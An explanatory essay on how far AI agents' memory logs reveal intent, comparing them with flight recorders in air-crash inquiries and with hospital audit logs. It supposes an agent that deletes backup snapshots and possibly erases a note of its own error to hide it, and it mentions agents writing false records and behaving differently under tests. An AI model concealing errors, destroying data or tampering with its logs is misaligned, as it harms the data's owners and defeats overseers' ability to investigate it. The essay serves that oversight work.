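# What Logs of an AI Agent's Memory Can and Cannot Show About Its Intent

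## Agent memory, its logs, and what is meant by intent

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, and acts with little supervision. The model's parameters do not normally change while it works, so it needs agent memory to carry anything from one session to the next. Agent memory is text or data outside the model that the agent can write and then read in a later step or session. Memory operations include storing, retrieving, changing, summarising and deleting an item. The software around the agent can record every operation in a memory log, with its time, actor and item, and sometimes the item's content.

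After an agent has deleted a company's data or sent a private file to a stranger, its memory log is among the first records an investigator can open. The log gives a partial history of the information the agent asked for. It is much weaker evidence of what the agent was trying to do, which investigators also hope to learn from it.

### How an agent's memory works

At each step, a model works only from the text it receives, called its context. This includes the operator's instructions, the user's request, earlier turns and tool results. The context has a maximum length, and in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, it starts afresh with each session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* lists two things that carry over between sessions: instruction files that people write and notes that the agent writes for itself.

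Anthropic's *Memory tool*, a manual page for developers who build their own agents on the Claude models, documents the commands for such a memory, which is a directory of files. The model can output requests to view the directory or a file, create a file, replace a passage, insert text, delete, or rename. The developer's application handles each request on storage that the developer controls and returns a result as text, which joins the context. The operation performed can therefore differ from the one requested. For example, if the model requests the creation of a file that already exists, the application may return an error or overwrite the old file, and the manual allows either.

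To save a note with this tool, the model sends a create request that files it under a path. Other systems build an index so that the agent can search by words or by similarity of meaning. In a later session, the model looks for the note because, whenever the tool is on, Anthropic's interface adds an instruction to the prompt to view the memory directory before doing anything else. Looking at memory at the start of a session is therefore routine and is weak evidence of the agent's intent. The model sees a list of file names and sizes, picks a file, and receives its text. According to the tool's description, long files are cut off after 16,000 characters, and the model must request the rest by line number. It may later edit or delete the note.

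Text can also leave the context. Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary so that the agent can keep working, and Anthropic recommends using it with the memory tool for long tasks. Context editing, a companion feature from Anthropic, clears old tool results, which may include an earlier view of a memory file. An agent can therefore read a warning and later act without that warning in its context.

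In some designs, software selects what goes into the model's context. *Springdrift* (Brady, 2026) describes a system for long-running agents in which a component rebuilds the context for each cycle, with a default limit of 8,000 characters. The component ranks the material from 1 to 10 and, when the total is too long, shortens or drops the lower-ranked material. An item can therefore be stored, and even turn up in a search, without the model ever receiving it.

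*Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) surveys 435 works on persistent agents and follows stored items through a cycle of writing, validating, organising, retrieving, acting, updating, forgetting, auditing and rolling back. The literature concentrates on the first half of that cycle, giving more attention to storing and finding items than to accounting for them afterwards. One of the survey's criteria for judging a stored item is its provenance, meaning which source produced it, when, and through what changes.

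### What one real audit log records

The source code of zeroclawlabs, an AI assistant written in Rust, includes an audit trail for memory. In version 0.6.9, the trail is a database table with columns for the operation, the item's key (its name), namespace, session, time, and free-form metadata. The contents of these columns vary by operation.

| Operation | What the row holds | What the row lacks |
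|---|---|---|
| store | key, session | the content |
| recall (search) | the search query, session | the items that came back, and how many |
| get (fetch by key) | key | the session, and whether the item existed |
| list | session | the category asked for, and the items listed |
| forget | key | the session, and whether anything disappeared |

No column records who called the function, so a row does not show whether the caller was the model, a user or another program. The software writes each row before it runs the operation, so a row is evidence only of an attempt. If writing the row fails, the software runs the operation anyway, so a missing row does not prove that nothing happened. The trail is off unless the operator turns it on, and a built-in function deletes rows older than a chosen number of days. The trail is also not tamper-evident, so it gives readers no way to detect later changes.

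### A log of seven lines

Suppose an agent looks after a shop's order database at night. On 2 March it imports a batch of orders. On 9 March, with the disk nearly full, it deletes the backup snapshots from February. The database fails the next day and the shop cannot restore it. The import also turns out to have damaged some orders, and the deleted snapshots were the only copy of the orders from before the import. The invented log below uses shortened forms of the zeroclaw columns. Its last line comes from a separate log of tool calls, because the memory table doesn't record actions outside memory.

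```
1  02 Mar 09:14  session 41  store   key=disk-policy
2  02 Mar 09:20  session 41  store   key=import-error
3  09 Mar 02:00  session 58  list
4  09 Mar 02:01  session 58  recall  query=free disk space
5  09 Mar 02:01  -           get     key=disk-policy
6  09 Mar 02:03  -           forget  key=import-error
7  09 Mar 02:04  session 58  TOOL    delete_snapshots /backup/feb  ok
```

| Line | What it proves | What it leaves open |
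|---|---|---|
| 1 | Some caller tried to store an item under this name | What the policy was and who set it |
| 2 | The same, for a name that suggests a fault | Whether the note reported an error or its repair |
| 3 | Session 58 asked for a list of items | Which names the list contained |
| 4 | Session 58 searched memory with these words | Which items came back |
| 5 | Some caller asked for the policy note | Whether it was session 58, and whether the note arrived whole |
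| 6 | Some caller tried to remove the error note | Whether this was tidying or concealment |
| 7 | Session 58 deleted the snapshots | Why |

Line 6 raises the probability of concealment, because the agent erased its note of an error and one minute later destroyed the only evidence of that error. But agents often delete notes, and a sample prompt in Anthropic's manual permits the model to delete files that are no longer relevant. How much the line raises the probability depends on how often this agent deletes notes on nights when nothing goes wrong, which can't be determined from a seven-line log.

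The rest of the context is missing from the log. The shop owner may have written "clear the February backups if you must" in the request that opened session 58, or a disk monitor may have returned an alarm with a suggested command. Either text would explain line 7 even if memory played no part. To recover that text, an investigator needs the transcript, a fuller record of the run that includes the model's inputs, outputs and tool calls. If the operator keeps it, the transcript also includes the reasoning text the model wrote before acting (its chain of thought).

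The log also lacks the items that the search did not return. If memory held a third note, "never delete backups without asking", the log would be the same whether the search on line 4 returned that note or ranked it too low to return. A reader therefore could not tell from the log whether the agent acted against a rule it had just received or acted without the rule.

The third gap is the model's computation, which no memory log records. Between line 6 and line 7, the model turned everything in its context into a series of probabilities for the next piece of text, and the software sampled a delete command from them. Better logging does much to close the first two gaps. Brady's system records every model call, tool call and safety decision in a tree, and keeps its memory stores append-only, so that an operator can trace any stored fact to the cycle that created it. Brady describes the resulting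 decisions as fully reconstructable. An operator can use such a log to reconstruct the sequence of inputs, outputs and checks around a decision, but the log does not record which input determined the decision.

### Four questions in place of one

"Did the agent mean to do it?" runs several questions together, and different evidence bears on each.

Access means what information the agent had in front of it when it acted. In *True Believers*, an essay on how we attribute beliefs, Dennett (1981) observed that exposure to something is normally enough for a person to know about it, which is why nobody believes "I didn't know the gun was loaded" from someone who watched it being loaded. A reader may draw the same inference from a memory log, but a fetch on line 5 doesn't amount to exposure if the application cut the note off or a later clean-up removed it before the agent acted.

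The information influenced the agent if it changed what the agent did. The agent may have fetched the disk policy and then done exactly what it would have done anyway. The direct test is a counterfactual rerun, in which the investigator runs the agent again from the same state, changing only the policy note, and sees whether it still deletes the snapshots. Since models usually draw their output partly at random, the investigator has to repeat the run with each version of the note and compare how often the agent deletes the snapshots.

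Purpose asks what outcome the act was meant to bring about. The snapshots' deletion freed disk space, removed the evidence of a bad import, and left the shop without a backup. Any of the three might have been the point, and so might some combination. (Criminal law adds grades of its own, such as the difference between wanting a result and merely foreseeing it.)

An agent has a standing goal if it pursues the same outcome across situations. An agent that hides one error on one night because of an odd prompt is less worrying than one that hides errors wherever it finds them, under other instructions and in other jobs. Even a complete log of a single incident covers only one situation.

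### When an outcome counts as intended

*Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) gives an exact definition of purpose. It starts from a simple test, under which an agent intends an outcome if it would have acted differently had its act made no difference to that outcome. The paper shows that this test fails with the example of Louis, who plants a bomb at a table where two people will have lunch and gains 50 units of value from each death. If the first victim had been certain to die of a heart attack anyway, Louis would still have planted the bomb to kill the second, and the reverse is also true, so by the simple test he intended neither death.

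The repair is to test sets of outcomes. Write *a* for the act, *a′* for an alternative that the agent could have chosen, and *Y* for a set of outcomes. The agent acted in order to affect *Y* if

expected value of *a* ≤ expected value of *a′*, with *Y* held as *a* would have made it,

and if no smaller set passes the same test. Put in words, once the agent is going to get *Y* regardless, it has no reason left to prefer *a*. Louis fails to lose interest when one death is certain and loses interest when both are, so he intended both. The requirement that the set be minimal keeps mere by-products out.

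*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) corrects a fault in the next step of the 2018 definition, which moves from affecting something to intending a particular result. The 2018 definition picks the best result that the agent thinks possible, even if the agent can't control it. Suppose a video recommender is rewarded when the user keeps watching, and the user sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The sleeping user is the best case for the recommender, so the 2018 definition counts the viewing as intended only then, even though the recommender didn't cause it. Ward and colleagues also hold outcomes fixed in particular circumstances, but they look for the smallest set of circumstances that removes the agent's reason to act, which leaves only results that the agent believed it could cause. Their example of a by-product is a man who burns down his garage for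 the insurance and destroys another person's car. He knew the fire would destroy the car but did not intend it to, because he would have lit the fire even if the car had been doomed anyway.

To apply the test to the invented log, we have to specify what the agent values, because the log doesn't record it. Suppose three agents can either delete the snapshots, which takes one unit of effort, or do nothing. They differ only in what they value. The first values free disk space, the second values the disappearance of the old records, and the third values each half as much.

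| The agent's values | Delete | Do nothing, space free anyway | Do nothing, records gone anyway | Do nothing, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Space 10, concealment 0 | 9 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Space 0, concealment 10 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Space 5, concealment 5 | 9 | 5 | 5 | 10 |

All three agents can leave the same seven log lines, but their intentions differ. The first stops deleting if the space is free anyway (10 is greater than 9), so its purpose was to free space. The second stops if the records are gone anyway, so its purpose was concealment. Neither change alone stops the third, which intended both outcomes together, as Louis did. The actual harm is that the shop can't restore its data. None of the agents gives that any weight, so under this definition none of them intended it.

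An experiment can tell the agents apart. Ward and colleagues turn the definition into a behavioural test that requires no knowledge of the agent's values. The investigator guarantees an outcome, runs the agent again, and counts the outcome as intended if the agent now does something else. In the shop's case, an investigator would enlarge the disk, or plant a second copy of the old records where the agent knows the owner has already found it. The second change is informative, but it makes concealment impossible rather than guaranteed. To match the definition exactly, the records would have to vanish on their own. An investigator who made only one change at a time would see the third agent delete the snapshots every time and might wrongly conclude that neither outcome mattered to it.

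Ward and colleagues tried the test on GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023. When a user with a suspected heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, the model told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the question mentioned that an ambulance was on its way, the model recommended the aspirin. By the definition, one purpose of the first answer was to get the user to seek help. When instructed to make a user say "banana", the model dropped hints until the user said the word, and it kept going if the user said "apple".

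Another of their trials went wrong. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The added sentence guaranteed that the user would know how to make C-4, but it probably also alerted the model to what the text was, or tipped its balance between being helpful and being harmless. Applying the test mechanically would lead to the less plausible conclusion that the model had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. Any rerun that changes the context with words can have this kind of side effect. For example, telling the shop's agent that the disk has room also tells it that somebody is paying attention to the disk.

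The verdict also depends on which variables the investigator includes in the model, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner concede. In their example, an agent diverts a runaway trolley onto a loop of track, where hitting one man stops it before it reaches five others. The agent intended only the hit if the model has separate variables for being hit and dying, but it also intended the death if a single variable covers both. Similarly, an investigator whose only variable is whether the snapshots are gone cannot distinguish between an agent that wanted to free up space and one that wanted to hide something.

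An act that looks deceptive may also have no deceptive purpose. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives the example of a dog that whines at the door, is let out because its owner believes it needs to go, and then plays in the garden. The dog may have meant to make its owner believe this, or it may only have learned that whining opens doors. One can tell which by watching what the dog does when its owner is plainly sceptical. Training can likewise leave a model with a habit of clearing error notes at the end of a job, which on line 6 would look exactly like a cover-up. The paper concludes that labelling an act as strategic deception requires knowing what the model would have done in similar situations with different beliefs.

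### Whether a model has intentions at all

The discussion so far treats the agent as having reasons, but philosophers disagree about whether a language model has them. Dennett made the classic case for saying it does. Taking what he called the intentional stance towards a system means assuming that it is rational, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act accordingly. The method works on people, chess computers and, in a small way, thermostats, and Dennett held that any system whose behaviour it predicts reliably and extensively is a believer in the fullest sense. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this to AI, arguing that if attributing agency to these systems is useful, that is at least good evidence that they are agents. Sceptics reply that usefulness to an observer is the wrong kind of evidence. A thermometer's reading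 is about the temperature only for the people who read it. Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a language model's outputs likewise have meaning only for their readers, and that drawing the next word from a learned distribution is no more a choice than a dice roll is. On this view, the intentional stance explains how we predict a model's behaviour but establishes nothing about what its states mean to it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, go further and deny that the outputs have literal meaning, arguing that models cannot plausibly have the intentions that meaning requires.

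Part of this dispute can be tested empirically. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) asked models 16 differently framed questions about each of 500 cases in three fields: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, whether a player in the party game Werewolf is the werewolf, and how a social science experiment came out. They then checked whether one number per case, interpreted as the model's degree of belief, could predict answers they had held back. The number ranked the held-back answers correctly in roughly 80 to 95 per cent of comparisons for highly capable models, but did much worse for weaker ones. This result supports Dennett's side, and the support is stronger for more capable models. However, the study concerns beliefs about yes-or-no facts, so it does not show that a model's aims are equally coherent.

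Claims about access and influence hold whichever side is right, because they concern what text reached the model and whether that text changed its output. Claims about purpose also hold if they mean only that the agent stops when the outcome is assured, which is what the rerun test measures, but the agent's behaviour must be regular enough for the test to give a stable result. Finding that a model has a hidden standing goal, or that it was scheming (covertly pursuing a goal that its developers or users would reject, while appearing to comply), requires more of this regularity, across many situations. The sceptics' argument would instead rule out blaming the model. If Keshet is right, a model can be shown to act for a purpose in the behavioural sense and still not be answerable for it, and responsibility stays with the people and institutions that designed, deployed and used it.

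## Flight recorders and disputes over what a pilot intended

Nobody doubts that pilots have intentions, so the only problem after an air crash is finding evidence of what the pilot intended. Investigators have used purpose-built recorders for more than half a century, but they still sometimes disagree about what a pilot was doing in a few well-recorded seconds.

### What the two recorders capture

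An airliner carries a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. The data recorder samples parameters at fixed intervals, including airspeed, altitude, engine speed, and the positions of control surfaces, levers and switches. US rules require airliners built since 2002 to record 88 parameters, and newer aircraft record many more. The voice recorder takes sound from the pilots' microphones and from another that covers the whole cockpit, so it also picks up alarms, clicks and knocking.

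Flight data recorders and cockpit voice recorders both overwrite their oldest material. Voice recorders of the 1990s commonly kept 30 minutes. After Air India flight 171 crashed at Ahmedabad in June 2025, investigators downloaded about 49 hours of flight data, covering six flights, and two hours of audio, according to the *Preliminary Report* (2025) from India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau.

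The memory sits in an armoured case designed to survive an impact of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a fire at 1,100 °C, and deep water. The Air India aircraft, a Boeing 787, had two units, each storing both data and sound. The tail unit was too badly damaged for a normal download, but the forward unit, which has its own power supply, survived.

Pilots have little control over flight recorders. They cannot edit the data or choose what the recorders sample, and the voice recorder's erase button normally works only on the ground with the parking brake set. On many aircraft, however, they can cut the power to a recorder by pulling a circuit breaker.

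Recorded data can correct conclusions drawn from wreckage. At Ahmedabad, investigators found both thrust levers near idle, but the AAIB reported that the data showed them at take-off thrust until impact. Both fuel switches were found in the RUN position, so the wreckage did not show that the fuel had been off seconds earlier. But a recorded switch position does not identify who moved the switch. The zeroclaw audit trail has the same gap because it has no column for the caller.

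### Germanwings 9525

On 24 March 2015, a Germanwings Airbus A320 flying from Barcelona to Düsseldorf descended steadily into the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. France's investigation bureau, the BEA, published its final report a year later. The captain had left the cockpit at cruising altitude. Within about a minute, the selected altitude, the height at which the autopilot levels off, went from 38,000 feet to 100 feet, and the aircraft began to descend.

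The flight recordings are strong evidence against a slip or a medical collapse, either of which could in principle explain a descent with one pilot in the cockpit. Someone changed the target speed several times on the way down, and the voice recorder picked up breathing. It also picked up the door buzzer, knocking, the captain's calls to be let in and what sounded like violent blows on the door. The co-pilot did not answer the captain or the controllers, who called repeatedly.

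The data recorder also held data from the outbound flight that morning. The captain had left the co-pilot alone on that flight too, and the selected altitude had gone to 100 feet several times before returning to a normal value. The aircraft was already descending on a controller's instruction, so the changes had no visible effect. One such selection might be a mistake, but several on one flight, followed by the same selection on the next, look like rehearsal.

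Here the recordings are almost enough to answer all four questions, which is unusual. The cockpit sounds show what the co-pilot could hear (access), and his failure to react shows that the pleas and radio calls did not change what he did (influence). The locked door and continued descent suggest that he acted deliberately, and the earlier flight shows that it was not a sudden impulse. Even so, the BEA looked beyond the recorders before it attributed the crash to the "deliberate and planned action of the co-pilot". He had a history of depression, and his employer did not know that a doctor had recommended psychiatric hospital treatment two weeks before the crash. German prosecutors found searches about suicide and cockpit doors on his tablet computer. Evidence of a standing goal has to come from more than one situation, and in this case most of it came from outside the aircraft.

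### EgyptAir 990 and SilkAir 185

EgyptAir flight 990, a Boeing 767 bound from New York to Cairo, dived into the Atlantic on 31 October 1999 with 217 people on board. Because the plane crashed in international waters, Egypt had the right to lead the inquiry, but it delegated the inquiry to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The two countries drew opposite conclusions from the same recordings.

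The captain had left the relief first officer alone at the controls. The autopilot disconnected, the throttles moved to idle, and the elevators, the tail surfaces that raise or lower the nose, moved to push the nose down. The relief first officer repeated an Arabic phrase that the NTSB translated as "I rely on God". The captain returned and asked what was happening and whether the other man had shut the engines. The fuel switches had moved to cutoff. The left and right elevators, which normally move together, then moved in opposite directions, the left to raise the nose and the right to lower it.

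The NTSB took the split as a sign that the two pilots were working against each other. It tested elevator system failures by calculation and in a simulator, and found none that both matched the recorded movements and would have been impossible for a crew to overcome. Egypt's civil aviation authority argued that a mechanical defect was more likely, citing sheared rivets in the right elevator's mechanism. The NTSB attributed that damage to the impact. The NTSB's account explains more of the record, because an elevator fault would not by itself move the throttles and the fuel switches. Under the mechanical theory, the crew must have moved them in response to an emergency, which the captain's surprised questions make harder to believe.

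The recording is much weaker evidence of purpose. The phrase is a common expression of piety that a man might use when preparing to die, when frightened by a failing aircraft, or when starting an ordinary task. Early press reports said the relief first officer had announced that he had made his decision, but those words were not on the tape. In 2002 the NTSB attributed the crash to his control inputs but said that the "reason for the relief first officer's actions was not determined." On the NTSB's reading, the recorders showed what he did and that the captain's intervention did not end it. Establishing why he did it would have required evidence about the man himself, and the evidence the inquiry had did not settle the matter.

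Both flight recorders on SilkAir flight 185 stopped before the aircraft's fatal dive. The Boeing 737 was cruising from Jakarta to Singapore on 19 December 1997 when its voice recorder stopped. The crew was still answering the radio normally some minutes later. The data recorder stopped about six minutes after the voice recorder, and within roughly a minute the aircraft began a near-vertical dive into a river in Sumatra, killing 104 people.

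It is unlikely that two recorders would stop so close together, just before a dive, by chance. A pilot could have pulled both circuit breakers. Months earlier, after a disagreement with a co-pilot, the captain had pulled the voice recorder's breaker to preserve the recording. This is evidence that he knew how to do it, and also that a pilot may do it without meaning to crash. Indonesia's investigators could not establish why either recorder had stopped, and their December 2000 report gave no cause for the accident. The NTSB, which had taken part in the investigation, disagreed in a letter, concluding that the crash "can be explained by intentional pilot action", most likely the captain's. It based this on the wreckage, including a tail stabiliser set to the nose-down limit of the electric trim control, and on simulations in which no single mechanical failure reproduced the radar path.

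Investigators also looked for a motive. The captain had lost money trading shares, but Singapore's police found no evidence that he or anybody else in the crew had suicidal tendencies or a reason to cause the crash. In 2004 a Los Angeles jury, which did not get to consider the official conclusions, blamed a rudder valve and ordered its manufacturer to pay three families $43.6 million. Investigators could not answer any of the four questions about the dive itself from the recorders. The gap in the record, like a missing stretch in a memory log, was still evidence, though weaker than a recording would have been. The weight of either kind of gap depends on how often recording stops for innocent reasons.

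### Air India 171

In the Air India crash, the recorders were running, and the timing of the fuel switch movements is known to the second. The aircraft left the ground at 08:08:39 UTC on 12 June 2025. It reached its top speed, 180 knots, at about 08:08:42, and immediately afterwards the fuel switches of both engines went from RUN to CUTOFF, one second apart. According to the AAIB, one pilot then asked the other why he had cut off the fuel, and the other replied that he had not. About ten seconds after the cutoff, the switches began returning to RUN, too late to recover thrust at that height. A pilot made a distress call at 08:09:05. The crash killed 241 of the 242 people on board and 19 on the ground.

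The short exchange is consistent with several accounts. If the pilot who answered was right that he hadn't moved the switches, either his colleague had or neither pilot had. He might also have moved them without realising it, or lied. The question is no more conclusive, since a pilot who had moved the switches himself could have asked it. The News Minute's *'Why did you cut off fuel?'* pointed out that the AAIB had neither released the full transcript nor identified which pilot said what. The co-pilot was flying and the captain was monitoring, but those duties don't establish which of them, if either, moved the switches.

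A technical explanation is also hard to assess from the recording. The fuel switches lock in place, so a pilot must lift a switch before moving it. In 2018 the US Federal Aviation Administration warned that some Boeing 737s had switches with the lock disengaged, and noted that other models, including this aircraft's, used a similar design. Air India had not carried out the suggested inspections, which were advisory. The airline had replaced the throttle control module in 2019 and 2023 for reasons unconnected with the switches, and AAIB found no report of a switch defect since the second replacement.

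In July 2026 a minister told parliament that investigators had so far found no defect in the locking mechanism (Xinhua, *Indian gov't says no defects found in fuel switch*, 2026). The thrust control module was still being examined (IANS, *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*, 2026). A sound lock makes accidental movement less likely, but it cannot show that a pilot moved the switches, or why. For now the recordings give part of the answer about access, because the exchange shows that both pilots knew within seconds that the fuel was off, or at least that one of them thought so. Questions of influence and purpose arise only once someone establishes that a person moved the switches.

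The AAIB had expected to finish its draft final report in October 2026. It had not released a final report by mid-November, when the government's lawyer told the Supreme Court that the investigation was nearly finished and asked for two to three more weeks. Roy reported in *Air India crash probe nearing completion* that the court agreed and told its staff to list the case again after two weeks. The captain's father and a pilots' federation are asking the court for an independent inquiry. They object that the preliminary report focused on the pilots' actions without conclusive evidence.

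### Why accident inquiries stop short of blame

All four inquiries took place under Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, which contains the rules for accident investigations set by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency. Annex 13 makes prevention the sole objective of an investigation and leaves blame and liability to separate proceedings. One reason is that engineers, controllers and surviving crew are more likely to admit mistakes to an investigator who is not building a case against them. Another is that preventing future accidents may not depend on whether anyone was guilty. For example, an airline can improve a switch guard whether a pilot moved the switch by accident or on purpose.

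The rule allows findings about intent. After the Germanwings crash, the BEA needed one to support its recommendations on the limits of medical confidentiality and the financial pressure on pilots who lose their licence. If investigators suspect a deliberate criminal act, Annex 13 requires them to inform the security authorities, which can also make intent a diplomatic matter. In November 1999 the NTSB prepared to hand the EgyptAir case to the FBI, but held back after Egypt objected. A report may leave motive open because the evidence was insufficient, or only because prevention did not require an answer. Readers looking for a verdict on the pilot can easily mistake either kind of report for an acquittal.

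Confidentiality has a similar rationale, since pilots might speak less freely if cockpit recordings could be made public. In the Air India case, the AAIB told the Supreme Court that Indian rules impose an "absolute statutory prohibition" on publishing cockpit audio, according to Yadav's *Air India crash report likely in Oct*. The bureau also opposed giving the recordings to an outside committee, according to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026). But it had already published a paraphrase of the most damaging exchange. A man who lost three relatives in the crash asked whether this selective disclosure was meant to shift blame onto the pilots, and how anyone could check a summary without the raw data, according to The Pioneer's *AI-171 crash victims’ kin seek black box data* (2026).

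His second question is hard to answer. Two sentences without the surrounding sound, tone or speakers' names were enough to make the public suspect a pilot, but people had too little information to test that suspicion. An AI company that publishes one striking passage from an agent's transcript puts its readers in the same position.

### A flight recorder for AI

In *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017), the roboticist Alan Winfield and the computer scientist Marina Jirotka argued that every robot and autonomous system should carry the equivalent of a flight data recorder, continuously storing sensor readings and relevant internal states. Without one, they said, investigators would struggle to find out why a robot had hurt somebody, and nobody could be properly held to account. Despite its name, the box makes no ethical judgements. In 2022 Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues published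 a draft open standard for such recorders in social robots, which interact with people in places such as homes and schools. Their group also worked through an imagined accident with a home-assistance robot, in which investigators combined the recorder's data with interviews.

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) applies the approach to language-model agents. It recommends that companies keep activity logs and give investigators documentation of the system and information about the tools the agent could use. Logs alone would not be enough, because the same command can result from different instructions or a faulty tool.

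An agent is easier to investigate than a pilot in one respect. A flight data recorder may show that a warning light came on, but not whether the pilot saw it. A complete transcript can show whether an agent saw a warning. The agent's memory entries are a different kind of evidence, closer to a pilot's logbook than to a flight data recorder, because the agent writes them itself.

The comparison is weaker on control, because an agent may have more control over its log than a pilot has over a flight recorder. A pilot can stop the recording but cannot write a false altitude into it. An agent with broad permissions may be able to alter or delete its own log, and agents have written false records, so the log has to be stored where the agent has no write access. Oversight also differs, because governments require flight recorders and a public body usually reads them, while an agent's operator often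 decides what to log and then investigates its own product.

The largest difference is that air investigators can rerun the aircraft in a simulator but cannot rerun the pilot. The Indian government's lawyer said that investigators had run four simulation tests requested by a petitioner, according to The Pioneer's *Final report of AAIB in Ahmedabad plane crash to be filed* (2026). A simulator can show how a 787 responds when its fuel is cut off, or whether a broken elevator would produce a recorded dive, but not whether the relief first officer of EgyptAir 990 would have acted differently if the captain had stayed in his seat. An investigator can often answer that kind of question about a language model with a counterfactual rerun.

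To rerun the agent, an investigator needs the same version of the model, the full context, the settings that govern its random choices, and a copy of the files and services it was using. The operator may not have kept all of these, the provider may have retired the model, and a website the agent visited may have changed. A memory log of keys and times contains almost none of this, so a recorder meant to support reruns has to keep far more than one meant only to reconstruct a sequence of events.

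Reruns also let an investigator see how a model behaves on other occasions. The BEA had this kind of evidence from one earlier Germanwings flight that morning, when the co-pilot had also been alone in the cockpit, and it was lucky that the recorder still held it. A model may be running in thousands of sessions at once, and an investigator can search those for the same behaviour or construct new situations to test for it. These sessions and tests are the closest available substitute for the medical history and private searches that helped to explain the co-pilot's actions, although the tests could mislead if the model behaves differently when it detects them.

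## Hospital access logs and database auditing

A hospital's log shows that a nurse opened a patient's record at 10:16 on a Monday morning. In the United States, the federal privacy law HIPAA allows this for treatment, billing and a few other purposes, but not for curiosity. An auditor has to decide whether the nurse had a permitted purpose, starting from an entry that holds a time, a user, a patient and a code for the action, such as viewing lab reports.

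Most hospitals give far more people access to a record than will ever need it and look for misuse in the log afterwards, as *Explanation-Based Auditing* (Fabbri and LeFevre, 2011) describes. They do this because denying a doctor access in an emergency can harm the patient, and because staff move around, with some residents and medical students changing departments every week. Hospitals usually check the log only when a patient complains or is famous. An operator who gives an agent broad permissions and keeps a memory log is also relying on finding misuse afterwards.

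### Protecting the entries

The auditor first needs some assurance that nobody has altered the entry. One safeguard is append-only storage, which allows new entries but prevents changes to old ones. Companies sell hardware for this, but Crosby and Wallach (2009) note in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* that its security depends on the device working correctly. Another safeguard is separation of duties. The staff whose conduct the log records should not run it, and someone other than the person who runs it should also check it.

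A hash chain exposes changes even if the storage fails. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same code. In the chain, each code covers both the new entry and the code before it:

C<sub>i</sub> = H(C<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ X<sub>i</sub>)

Here X<sub>i</sub> is the entry, C<sub>i</sub> is its code, H is the hash function and ‖ joins two pieces of text. So that the codes can be worked out by hand, each entry in this example is just a patient's number, and arithmetic replaces H: multiply the previous code by 7, add the patient's number and keep the last three digits. The nurse opens the records of patients 214, 530 and 388. Later, someone changes 530 to 531 to hide the second access.

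| Entry | Patient | Code | Patient after the edit | Recomputed code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 214 | 214 | 214 | 214 |
| 2 | 530 | 028 | 531 | 029 |
| 3 | 388 | 584 | 388 | 591 |

If the editor leaves the old codes in place, entry 2 no longer matches its code. If the editor recomputes them, the chain is consistent again but ends in 591, so an auditor who wrote down 584 on Monday can see that the history has changed. With this toy arithmetic, the editor could still avoid detection by also changing the last patient to 381, which brings the final code back to 584. A real hash function makes such a compensating change infeasible to find.

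The protection therefore depends on someone outside holding an earlier code. Crosby and Wallach assume that the machine keeping the log is completely untrustworthy. It has to sign a new code after every entry, and whoever submitted the entry immediately passes that code to an auditor. Auditors also have to compare codes with each other, because whoever controls the machine could show one history to the hospital and another to a regulator. If that person knows that nobody will ever check a particular code, they can rewrite the entries it covers without being caught.

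Checking a long chain is slow because the auditor needs every entry between the one in question and a known code. Checking a random entry in a log of 80 million takes about 40 million hashes on average. Crosby and Wallach instead arrange the hashes in a tree, hashing entries in pairs, then the results in pairs, until a single code remains. An auditor can then confirm one entry with a proof of about 3 kilobytes, rather than the 800 megabytes a chain might need. The tree also lets the log-keeper delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. The zeroclaw trail deletes old rows without such a proof.

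An intact chain doesn't prove that the entries were true when the software wrote them. If a colleague used the nurse's unlocked terminal, the log names the wrong person and the chain preserves the mistake. Crosby and Wallach accept that a malicious user can insert garbage, and promise only that nobody can later hide or change an entry without detection. The chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. Someone who reads the chart over a colleague's shoulder leaves no entry, and neither does a program that reads the database by a route the logging software doesn't cover. An earlier design by Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, protects only the entries made before an attacker takes over the logging machine.

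A hash chain on the shop's seven-line log would show that nobody had removed or edited a line since the software wrote it, but it would not supply the missing caller on line 6 or the text of the deleted note.

### Tracing a result to its sources

A log may record that someone ran a search without recording which stored items produced the answer. Database researchers call the account of those items data provenance. *Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) divides it into why-provenance, the source data that influenced whether a result appeared, and where-provenance, the location from which the database extracted the result.

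*Provenance in Databases* (Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan, 2009) illustrates the difference with a travel website. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers, and another lists tours. A user asks for the name and number of every agency that offers a boat tour, and the answer includes BayTours, which has boats to Santa Cruz and to Monterey. The BayTours agency entry combined with either tour is enough to put BayTours in the answer. Each sufficient set of records is called a witness. The where-provenance of the phone number is a single cell in the agency table.

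Because the answer has two witnesses, deleting the Santa Cruz tour alone would not change it. Likewise, an agent that has read the same instruction in two notes may behave the same until both are removed. A test of influence that changes one thing at a time can therefore miss the effect, as with the shop's third agent.

Provenance would supply the search results missing from the zeroclaw trail. However, *Where-Provenance*, a manual page for ProvSQL, which adds provenance to the PostgreSQL database, warns that tracking individual cells adds overhead to every query. ProvSQL leaves this tracking off by default.

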